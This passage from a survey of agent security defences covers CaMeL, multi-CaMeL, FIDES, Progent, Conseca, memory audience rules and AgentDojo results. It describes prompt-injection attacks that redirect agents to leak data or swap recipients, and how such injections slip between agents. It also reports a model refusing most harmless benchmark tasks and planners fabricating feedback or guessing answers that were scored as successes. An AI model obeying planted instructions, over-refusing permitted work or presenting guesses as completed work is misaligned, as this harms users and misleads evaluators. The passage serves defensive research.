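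On the easier part of the test, an ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of the information it should have when there was no attack, but only 45.2% under a hijacking attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97.2% without an attack and 96.7% with one. It was less helpful, though, sharing 88.7% of the information it should have when there was no attack, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent withheld 86.8% under attack, compared with 31.4% for the ordinary agent.

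These scores partly measure agreement with Gemini's judgements, some of which were odd. One allowed a recruiter to learn the user's holiday preferences, on the grounds that employers need certainty when they schedule shifts. The minimiser also needs a precise task. When it was given only the general area, such as "recommend", rather than the user's request for a film for the evening, the average share of data withheld dropped from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking.

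AirGapAgent offers a weaker guarantee than CaMeL's checks because a language model, the minimiser, decides which data the agent receives. An outsider cannot get the agent to reveal an item the minimiser left out, though the agent may guess it from other data, such as a name from an email address. Even this guarantee assumes that the user's data is trustworthy. A real collection would include emails from other people, and one of them could write a message telling the minimiser that everything is relevant. The design is more convincing against accidental leaks. The model that wrote the covering note could not have disclosed information about Bob's contract to him if it had never received the personnel notes.

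### Memories with an audience

Long-term memory can leak information between sessions that are otherwise separate. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how three products handle this. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps all users' memories in one database and filters each search by user, agent, session and app.

This is enough only if each account is used by one person. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, keeps its memory in ordinary files. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) warns that when a household or laboratory shares one such file, data can leak between users even if their chats look separate. It recommends separate machines, containers or operating-system accounts for people with different levels of trust.

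Even an agent with a single owner can have this problem if it talks to other people. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) considers an assistant that joins its owner's private and group conversations. Suppose the owner tells Bob, in a chat with only the two of them and the assistant, that the company may close an office. The assistant files this under "Bob". When Bob and Alice are later in a group chat with the owner, a search for memories filed under "Bob" brings the news into the prompt, and the assistant may reveal it to Alice.

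Liu's remedy is to store each memory *F* with its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The memory may enter a conversation *C* only if

$$V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$$

where *V*(*C*) is the set of people present now. The owner, Bob and Alice are not a subset of the owner and Bob, so the news stays out of the group chat. A fact from the group chat may enter a later conversation with Bob alone. If the software can't establish who is present, it assumes that everyone is and admits only public facts.

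FIDES makes much the same comparison when an agent sends data to somebody. Liu makes it before the model reads anything, so a deceived model has no forbidden memory to reveal. But the model can't make harmless use of that memory either. If the rule applied to calendar entries, for example, the assistant couldn't check its owner's private calendar to suggest a time to the group.

In 79 artificial scenarios, no forbidden memory entered a prompt. As Liu acknowledges, this follows from the rule and isn't evidence of resistance to attack. An audit of the ways memories can reach a prompt was more informative. It showed that one store writes summaries that merge facts from several conversations without recording each fact's source. The software can't check whether a given audience may see such a summary, so it withholds the summary from everyone but the owner.

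The rule has limits even when the software applies it perfectly. A false memory planted in a group chat can still mislead that group and the owner, though it can't spread to new people. The rule also doesn't depend on the task, so if the owner mentioned heart surgery to the assistant in private, that memory is available the next time the owner privately asks for a restaurant booking. Liu leaves the agent's actions out of scope.

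Checks on single memories can also miss what several reveal together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a set of 288 artificial cases in which no single session contains the sensitive fact, but an agent can infer it by combining memories from several sessions. The agent may then state the fact in an ordinary answer that didn't require it. In tests of six memory systems, the risk depended more on how the retrieved memories connected than on which details they contained. Liu's rule reduces the harm somewhat, since everyone present already belonged to the audience of each memory, but they may not have inferred the fact themselves.

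### One agent's output as another's instruction

Some systems divide a job among agents. An orchestrator sends instructions to specialists in areas such as email and databases. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that "individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." *Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates this problem for CaMeL.

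Take the request about Bob's document again, with Mallory's address planted in the meeting notes. An orchestrator extracts the address and passes the job on:

```
mail_agent(f"Send the quarterly report to {address}.")
```

The orchestrator's interpreter records that `address` came from the notes, but the mail agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request. The mail agent's interpreter therefore tags Mallory's address as coming from a trusted source. A policy that checks only sources would have blocked the email in a single agent, but it allows the email here.

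*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this failure boundary laundering and reports a test of it with three agents, all running GPT-5.2 under CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but a database entry contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The attack did not change the programs of the orchestrator or the database agent, but it added a step to the messaging agent's program that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

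The paper also proves that the problem arises whenever agents are arranged in a tree, with each one taking instructions from a single superior. Suppose some tool returns untrusted data, and users may ask for any two calls where the second depends on the result of the first. The agent with that tool must have a subordinate or a superior. If it has a subordinate, some request will make it put the tool's result into the subordinate's instructions. If it has a superior, the superior can receive the result and send it back as a new instruction. In both cases, untrusted data can shape an agent's plan.

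The paper's remedy, the separate argument for tool outputs, is called multi-CaMeL. For Bob's document, the call becomes:

```
mail_agent("Send the quarterly report to the given address.",
           variables={"address": address})
```

The mail agent's program fetches the address by name. The interpreter ensures that the sentence does not depend on any tool's output and that variables keep their tags when they pass to the next agent. Mallory's address therefore arrives still tagged with the notes file as one of its sources, and a policy can block it.

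To test this, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which uses AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 35 attack goals but divides the tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, go to separate agents for email, calendar and files. Dividing the tools hardly changed the difficulty. Without CaMeL or attacks, five models completed an average of 67.7% of the tasks in the original version and 67.6% in the divided one. (The paper prints averages of 71.0% and 71.7%, which don't match the rows in its table.) Each model then faced 949 attacks in each of three set-ups: no CaMeL, CaMeL inside each agent separately, and multi-CaMeL. The researchers measured task completion in runs without attacks.

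| Model | Attacks that succeeded: none / separate / multi | Tasks completed: none / separate / multi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 91.1% / 84.4% / 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

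Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its completion figures cover only the other 45.

Multi-CaMeL's measured advantage over separate CaMeL agents is small, at about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them boundary laundering. But AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to cross between agents, so the low number doesn't mean that boundary laundering is difficult. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and multi-CaMeL lowered its task completion rate by about 21 percentage points, which looks like a poor trade-off. The paper cautions that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against an unprotected GPT-5.5.

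None of these runs used policies. They measured whether planted text could add or change planned actions, so the tags that multi-CaMeL carries between agents never had to block anything. In this configuration, Mallory's substituted address would have gone through.

The researchers conclude that stronger models lose less performance from the added restrictions. Results on their second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, where agents answer questions about industrial equipment, only weakly support this. GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5% under multi-CaMeL, but Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9%. Most of the failures came from planning before data had arrived. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator's program did not detect the substitution and continued.

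Some of the completed tasks are also less impressive than they sound. In one, the user asked the agents to read two people's websites and message them with feedback. Under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's planner wrote the feedback into its program before any page had loaded. It complimented one owner on a "clean design", though the page contained only two sentences and the planted attack. The attack failed, and the paper presents the run as a success.

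Multi-CaMeL also inherits the interpreter's failure to track branches that a program skips, so untrusted data might still affect an instruction without the interpreter recording it. Its guarantee covers only systems whose agents form a tree. In other systems, agents communicate as equals or write to a shared memory, and there may be no single call at which to separate instructions from data.

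## Writing the policies and asking the user

Tags and labels supply facts about a tool call, but someone still has to write the rule that uses them. Ordinary code then enforces that rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. *SPA* points out that when each tool has its own policy, the system's security depends on every policy being correct and complete.

### One email rule and three ordinary requests

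Suppose a developer writes this rule for sending email:

```
allow send_email(to, content) only if every address in "to"
    (a) comes from the user's request or contacts, and
    (b) is a permitted reader of everything in "content"
otherwise deny
```

It looks sensible, and it would stop Mallory. It does less well on routine office work.

Nadia, a new client, has asked for the price list through a form on the company's website, and the user tells the agent to send it to her. Her address comes from the form, so test (a) fails. If the user types the address instead, test (b) fails, because only employees are permitted to read the price list.

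Suppose the user asks the agent to send the product roadmap to a mailing list, `partners@company.example`. The policy requires the recipient to be in the contacts and to have permission to read the roadmap, which anyone with a company address has. The list meets both requirements, but half of its subscribers work for outside resellers. The software could check each subscriber instead, but then a single subscriber without permission would block the message to everybody.

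The user asks the agent to forward a supplier's invoice, with the thread below it, to Carol in accounts. The permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients. Carol is neither, so test (b) fails. The developer could make the test pass by letting every employee read company email, but then Carol would also get a message further down the thread in which two managers discuss a colleague's illness.

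| Request | Test (a) | Test (b) | Decision | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list to Nadia, address from the form | Fails | Fails | Denied | False block |
| Price list to Nadia, address typed by the user | Passes | Fails | Denied | False block |
| Roadmap to the mailing list | Passes | Passes | Allowed | False permit |
| Thread to Carol | Passes | Fails | Denied | False block |
| Thread to Carol, all employees may read | Passes | Passes | Allowed | False permit |

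Most of these mistakes come from the lists of readers that the rule consults, so testing the rule's code would not reveal them.

### Rules from developers and administrators

Developers know what each tool can do, but they have to write its rules before they know what users will ask for. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two fixed policies on an agent with file and email tools. Without any policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 of 20 tasks. With a policy that blocked every change to the user's data, it completed none, since all the tasks required changes. With a policy that blocked only deletions, it completed an average of 12.2 tasks but still followed instructions in a planted email.

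Administrators know more about their own organisation, and can impose the same rules on all its agents. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools, each with a separate Python policy, will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody can audit centrally. They recommend Rego, an existing language for access rules, with shared modules for common requirements such as "share only within domain". They also propose three levels of risk:

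| Tier | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | List calendar events | A basic check of the data's origin |
| Yellow | Move a file to a shared folder | A quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted |
| Red | Send an email or transfer money | Full capability checks and multi-factor approval |

Data from an uploaded file would carry its own tag and could not reach an irreversible action unless someone with special authority granted an exception.

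Tallam and Miller intend the tiers to reduce the number of prompts. But email is in the red tier, so an agent that answers twenty messages a day would need multi-factor approval twenty times. The yellow tier's example, moving a file to a shared folder, is also riskier than it looks because it can disclose the file to everyone with access. They say that similar schemes preserved over 90% of legitimate workflows in evaluations, but they cite a general guide to access control and report no test of the tiers with CaMeL.

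### Rules drafted for one task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's proposed system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model reads the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and any context the developer has declared trustworthy, but not the emails or files the agent will open. For each tool function, the policy specifies whether the agent may call it, which text patterns the arguments must match, and why. Ordinary code checks every call against these patterns. If it refuses a call, it gives the planner the reason so the planner can try something else.

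In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The resulting policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only from Alice, to an address containing "@work.com", with "urgent" in the subject.

A fixed policy could hardly be this specific, but the draft has faults. A reply to a message titled "Server down" would fail the subject test. According to the model's stated reason, recipients must be users on the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address containing "@work.com", such as `eve@work.com.example.net`. Conseca relies on experts, possibly automated ones, to notice when a rule and its reason don't match.

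With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the permissive policy. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but the test used one planted message and a prototype built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

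Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limits. The policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that sees only trusted context can't predict what a data-dependent task, such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", will need.

Progent deals with such tasks by changing the policy during the run. In the rule language that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions on its arguments. For example:

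```
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

Conditions can use comparisons, lists and text patterns. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

1. A model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
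2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack. The model proposes allowing the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This gives the agent more permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes restricting Slack messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it immediately.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the injection fools the model into proposing permission to send email, that change also needs approval.

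The classification of changes doesn't depend on the model. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this condition for every possible argument. Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement, meaning the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval.

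Organisations, developers and users can all add permanent rules, which Progent checks in order of priority. It stops at the first layer that allows or forbids the call, so a lower layer can't override a higher one. For example, if a company's rule allows all email within its domain, an employee's rule against emailing a particular colleague has no effect.

With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining task completion. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

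### Is a model-written policy still a guarantee?

Enforcement is deterministic, but the same request might produce different policies at different times, and enforcement doesn't ensure that any of them matches what the user wanted.

Whether an attacker can influence the rules matters more than whether a model wrote them. Conseca's policy model reads only trusted context, so an attacker should have to find its mistakes and should not be able to cause them. This holds only if the context is trustworthy. The prototype trusted file names, for example, so an outsider's text could reach the policy model if the user saved an attachment without renaming it.

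Progent's model reads untrusted tool results when it updates a policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results may therefore lead it to relax the constraints. The solver prevents silent expansions, but it can't determine whether a proposed expansion is justified. In the main experiments, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement gave no protection in those runs, so the 1.0% attack success rate measures how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules.

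Shi and colleagues treat narrowing a policy as safe, but an attacker can sometimes benefit from it. In the request about Bob's document, if the first policy allows email to any address, an update that allows only Mallory's planted address narrows it. Progent would apply that update without asking the user, and would then block an email to Bob. If the first policy allows no email, adding Mallory's address expands it, and the user has to decide whether the address is Bob's.

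### Handing the decision to the user

An approval request lets the user decide instead of the policy, so the guarantee becomes that no forbidden call runs unless the user agrees. When Shi and colleagues simulated manual approval, the attack success rate against Progent on AgentDojo fell to zero, but they assumed a security-conscious user who would reject a malicious recipient.

Real users are less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual actions. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are harmless. In a better test, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to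 about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated classifier. The testers also might have been more careful if they had been protecting their own code, though reports of actual damage suggest that this wouldn't solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

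Even an attentive user may lack the information needed to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain this information. For Bob's document, the missing fact is where the address came from. CaMeL's tags could supply it, so tracking the origin of data can improve approval requests as well as automatic checks.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) responds to the fatigue objection by proposing that the agent ask the user only when a call breaks an information-flow policy, and that it prefer plans that avoid such calls. The paper also proposes measuring how many tasks an agent completes without any violation, which gives designers a reason to improve the plans rather than loosen the policy.

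A riskier way to reduce prompts is to learn from past approvals. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may mean that the system can safely automate them. But if people approve almost everything out of habit, the system would learn to do the same. As a safeguard, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they can do harm. An organisation shouldn't count reviewers' approval as a control without evidence that they catch errors.

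Safe defaults help people who never open the settings. Willison says he finds access policies hard to write even after two decades in application security, and he hopes for well-chosen defaults with a clear interface. But users can undo good defaults. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule to always allow certain shell commands, and these rules often allowed any Python program to run. Its new mode ignores the broadest of these rules and prohibits some actions that the classifier should never allow, such as sending secrets outside the company.

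The classifier, a different kind of safeguard from a policy, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's instructions, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Anthropic concedes that replacing careful manual review with the classifier would arguably be a step backwards. The classifier doesn't read tool results, which protects it from text planted there but also prevents it from checking where an argument came from.

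Users could also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. A plan approved in advance also can't include a value the agent hasn't found yet. The plan for Bob's document would be to send it to the address in the notes, and the user would reasonably approve that because it matches the request.

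### Checking the whole run before it starts

The policies discussed so far check one call at a time. They can't easily enforce a rule such as "resolve every ticket you open", because an agent breaks it by not making a call. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check such rules over an entire CaMeL plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's run-time checks still apply.

Their main example is an agent that handles security alerts. It may need to isolate a host, which means disconnecting a computer from the network, but company policy requires approval from the incident response team first. Suppose the planner writes this shortened version of their plan and leaves out the approval:

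```
1  alert  = get_last_alert(severity="HIGH")
2  host   = confirm_host("workstation-17")
3  ticket = create_incident_ticket("Possible compromise")
4  isolate_host(host)
5  resolve_incident(ticket)
```

CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite-state model. Each state represents a point in the program, with transitions to the states that could come next. States record facts such as which tools the plan has already called and whether an argument comes from an untrusted source. A model checker then tests the company's rules against every possible path through the model.

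The rules use temporal logic, whose formulas describe how a run may unfold. **A** means "on every path" and **E** means "on at least one path". Each pairs with a time operator: **G** ("in every state"), **F** ("eventually"), **X** ("in the next state") or **U** ("until").

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **AG**(isolate ⇒ approval requested) | The plan never isolates a host without having requested approval |
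| **A**[not isolate **U** host confirmed] | The plan confirms the host, and doesn't isolate it before then |
| **AG**(open ticket ⇒ **AF**(resolve or escalate)) | After opening a ticket, the plan always resolves or escalates it |
| **AG**(scan ⇒ **AX** not isolate) | Isolation never comes immediately after scanning attachments |
| **AG**(check payments ⇒ **EF** change password) | After checking payments, the plan can still reach a password change |

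The plan above violates the first formula at line 4. The model checker returns the path from line 1 to line 4 as a counterexample, and CaMeLoT uses it to prompt the planner for a repair. The planner can insert `request_ir_approval(ticket)` before line 4, and CaMeLoT checks the new version. CaMeLoT repeats this until a plan passes or it reaches a limit on repairs. A run-time check could also stop the isolation, but only after the agent had investigated the alert and opened a ticket.

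A proof about the plan guarantees only what the formula specifies. The first formula requires the plan to request approval, but doesn't require that anyone grant it. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so this formula protects the host only if the approval tool stops the run after a refusal. Another formula, **AF**(isolate), requires every path to isolate the host, so it would reject a plan that correctly isolates only high-importance hosts.

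The model also leaves out the conditions in `if` statements and treats both branches as possible. This can make a safe plan look unsafe:

```
if important: request_ir_approval(ticket)
if important: isolate_host(host)
```

In a real run, both conditions have the same value, so isolation always follows a request for approval. CaMeLoT also checks a path that skips the first line and runs the second, so it rejects the plan. The planner could fix this by putting both calls under one `if`. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a false rejection often requires only one round of repair, which is a smaller setback than a failed run.

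The researchers tested seven unsafe versions of a security plan, each written to violate one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only untrusted data caught one. This shows that temporal rules can express more than tracking untrusted data can, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to enforce. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that a model had generated. In one prompt, the user told the agent to skip the approval because time was short, so the company's rule had to override the user's instruction.

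The comparison on AgentDojo is more informative about false rejections. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools that change something. Most of the others depend on facts available only during the run. The researchers ran 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no injections. In 22 of them, the plan failed to do what the user asked under both systems. The other 75 divided as follows:

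| | CaMeL allowed | CaMeL blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **CaMeLoT allowed** | 42 | 9 |
| **CaMeLoT blocked** | 7 | 17 |

The systems agreed on 59 of the 75 tasks, but in 17 of those both blocked a harmless request. CaMeLoT also rejected seven plans that worked correctly under CaMeL. Six were in the office suite, where the trustworthiness of data often depends on who wrote it. CaMeLoT can't determine the author beforehand, so it treats the data as untrusted. Some of the seven plans might have passed after a revision, but the researchers had turned off repairs for policy violations.

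CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, to check that a plan does what the user asked. A model chooses from a fixed set of templates, such as "*b* only after *a*", and ordinary code produces the formula. This prevents malformed rules, which were common when a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote the logic directly, but a well-formed rule can still misstate the request. Across the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85, and Nikolaou and colleagues accepted three more in which an action was correctly conditional. In the remaining nine, the checker would have checked the plan against the wrong requirements.

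## Measured security and the tasks lost

Researchers who test capability isolation count how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes. Neither number means much without the other, since an agent that refused every tool call would stop every attack but be useless. Isolated agents fail some tasks because models plan badly when they can't see the data, and others because the right action depends on text that an outsider may have written.

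### Doing what an email asks

Suppose a user tells an agent to read the latest email and do what the sender asks. If the landlord has requested the rent, the agent should make a payment, but if a colleague wants to move a meeting, it should edit the calendar. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of actions is correct for every possible state of the user's data.

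No planner, however capable, can ignore untrusted text and still complete every task that depends on it. An agent that ignores this text does the same thing in any two inbox states that differ only in what an outsider wrote. If no single sequence of actions solves the task in both states, the agent fails in at least one.

The designer can accept this and have the agent refuse the task. The planner can also write branches for likely requests, such as payments and meetings, and the email's content then determines which one runs. Or the designer can let the planner read the email and rely on policies and the user's approval to limit what happens next. The last two options give the sender some influence.

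Branches work when the planner can list the possibilities, as in the meeting-request task. Foerster and colleagues use "data-dependent" more narrowly, for tasks whose required steps are themselves written in the untrusted data. "Do what it asks" is a task of this kind, and the planner can't list everything an email might ask for. It could, however, write a program like this:

```
for i in range(10):
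    tool = quarantined("Which tool does the email call for next?", email)
    args = quarantined("Which arguments should it have?", email)
    call(tool, args)
```

The planner fixes this program before the email is read, so no email can add a line to it. The program therefore has control-flow integrity in a formal sense, but the sender still chooses every action because the email's content determines which branches run. A fixed program protects the user only if it has few branches and each is specific.

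The request also makes it hard to define an attack. If Mallory's email asks for the salary file and the agent sends it, the agent has done what the user told it to do.

### What AgentDojo counts

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on a version of AgentDojo with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, set in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. Each injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to invite a stranger to the Slack workspace. The testers pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment and plant the attacker's text in data that the agent will read during the user task. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were met.

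The attack success rate is the share of these runs in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. It has several weaknesses as a measure of security:

- It applies only to the attacks in the test. Costa and colleagues used one called Tool Knowledge, a fixed text by an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. Nasr and colleagues found that defences can do well against fixed texts and still fail against an adaptive search.
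- A score of zero leaves some statistical doubt. For zero successes in 949 runs, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives a 95% confidence interval that extends to 0.4%, and that interval allows only for chance, not for a cleverer attacker.
- A model may fail to carry out an attack because it is incompetent. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, rarely carried out an attack even without CaMeL, but it also failed most of the harmless tasks.

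Costa and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by hand into three groups. Tasks in the first group are data-independent and need no language model to process untrusted text. Those in the second are also data-independent but need the quarantined model, for instance to write a summary. Those in the third are data-dependent.

| Environment | User tasks | Data-independent | Data-independent with quarantined model | Data-dependent |
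|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 21 | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

These shares correspond to 20 data-dependent tasks out of 97, and 16 of those 20 are in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. AgentDojo's designers chose the tasks, so the overall share of about 21% doesn't estimate how often real users make such requests.

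### Attacks on FIDES

With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner, an ordinary agent loop in which the model reads every tool result. Twenty-one succeeded against FIDES with its policies off, and none succeeded with them on.

Costa and colleagues write that almost all the attacks succeeded against the basic planner, but 152 successful attacks looks too low for that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* uses a slightly different version of AgentDojo, in which pairing user tasks with injection tasks gives 949 combinations. If the earlier version used by Costa and colleagues gave a similar number, about one attack in six succeeded.

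Without policies, FIDES did no better than Tool Filter, a much simpler defence that asks the model at the start which tools the task needs and removes the others. Tool Filter let through 20 injections. FIDES was vulnerable without policies because the planner could use the `inspect` tool to read an untrusted email and then continue as usual.

Costa and colleagues arrived at zero successful attacks with policies by correcting AgentDojo's count by hand. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks on FIDES and more on the other planners. Some were clearly scoring errors. For example, one check counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent requests the tool, even if the policy then blocks the call. In other cases, the attacker did get the intended result, but the policies allowed it. An injection could create a calendar event with no participants, or make the agent tell the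 user that a certain hotel is "incredibly gorgeous". Neither action leaks data, and the second needs no tool call, though it could still benefit the hotel. The result therefore shows only that no attack broke the policies, since some attacks still had an effect.

The labels also favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injection tasks targets it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will target. If it marks a field as trusted and an outsider finds a way to write there, the policies will not help.

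A stricter planner that keeps all untrusted values in variables it cannot inspect let through no real injections, even without policies. Multi-CaMeL also let none through. Most AgentDojo attacks try to make the agent take an extra action, which both designs prevent by keeping planted text away from the planner. Swapping Bob's address in the meeting notes requires no extra action. A perfect AgentDojo score is therefore good evidence of control-flow integrity but weak evidence that tags or labels protect a tool's arguments.

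### Tasks completed under FIDES

The next table gives the share of user tasks completed without attacks. The averages give each environment equal weight.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
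| GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| o1, basic | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| o1, basic with policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| o1, FIDES | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 77.6% |
| o1, FIDES with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have long superseded them, so the differences between rows matter more than the levels.

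Costa and colleagues highlight that FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies, by 16 percentage points with o1 and 8 with GPT-4o. The basic planner lost about half its tasks because one untrusted email restricts everything that follows. These comparisons show that selective hiding works much better under strict policies. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES with policies still completed about 23 percentage points fewer tasks with o1 and 34 fewer with GPT-4o.

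Travel is the exception. The basic planner kept its score there because most of the tools those tasks need are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted data, provided nothing private leaks. FIDES gained nothing from hiding the data, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

Attacks somewhat narrowed the gap between FIDES and the unprotected GPT-4o agent. Injections distracted the unprotected agent and lowered its average from 84.3% to 72.0%, while FIDES with policies stayed at about 50%. When a policy blocks a call, the planner receives a message explaining this and can continue with the user's task.

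Some tasks were completed more by luck than by planning. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but let the planner read the trusted amounts and dates. The planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. AgentDojo scored this as a success, and the change broke no policy, but a large rent payment might also have led the planner to change the password.

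The stricter planner without inspection guessed even more. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it found the only transaction dated 1 January and reported that amount. It also recommended highly rated hotels without reading any ratings. With GPT-4o, this planner completed 43.0% of the travel tasks, nearly all of which require reading untrusted text. With o1, it completed 2.0%, presumably because o1 more often stopped and reported that it lacked the information, so a lower score may mean that the agent is more honest.

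### CaMeL on newer models

Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with CaMeLoT using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks (50.5%). The next table separates the tasks CaMeL blocked from the 22 in which it allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted.

| Environment | Completed | Blocked | Failed for other reasons | Data-dependent tasks, from Costa and colleagues |
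|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 28 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Travel | 9 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Banking | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Slack | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

CaMeL blocked tasks most often in the environments with the most data-dependent tasks. In banking and Slack, the number of blocked tasks is very close to the number of data-dependent tasks, although they may not be the same tasks. CaMeL can complete a data-dependent task if an `if` statement covers the possibilities, and it can block a data-independent task if an argument comes from an untrusted source. The FIDES tests used looser policies that often ignored the labels of arguments, and these would have allowed some of the harmless requests that CaMeL refused.

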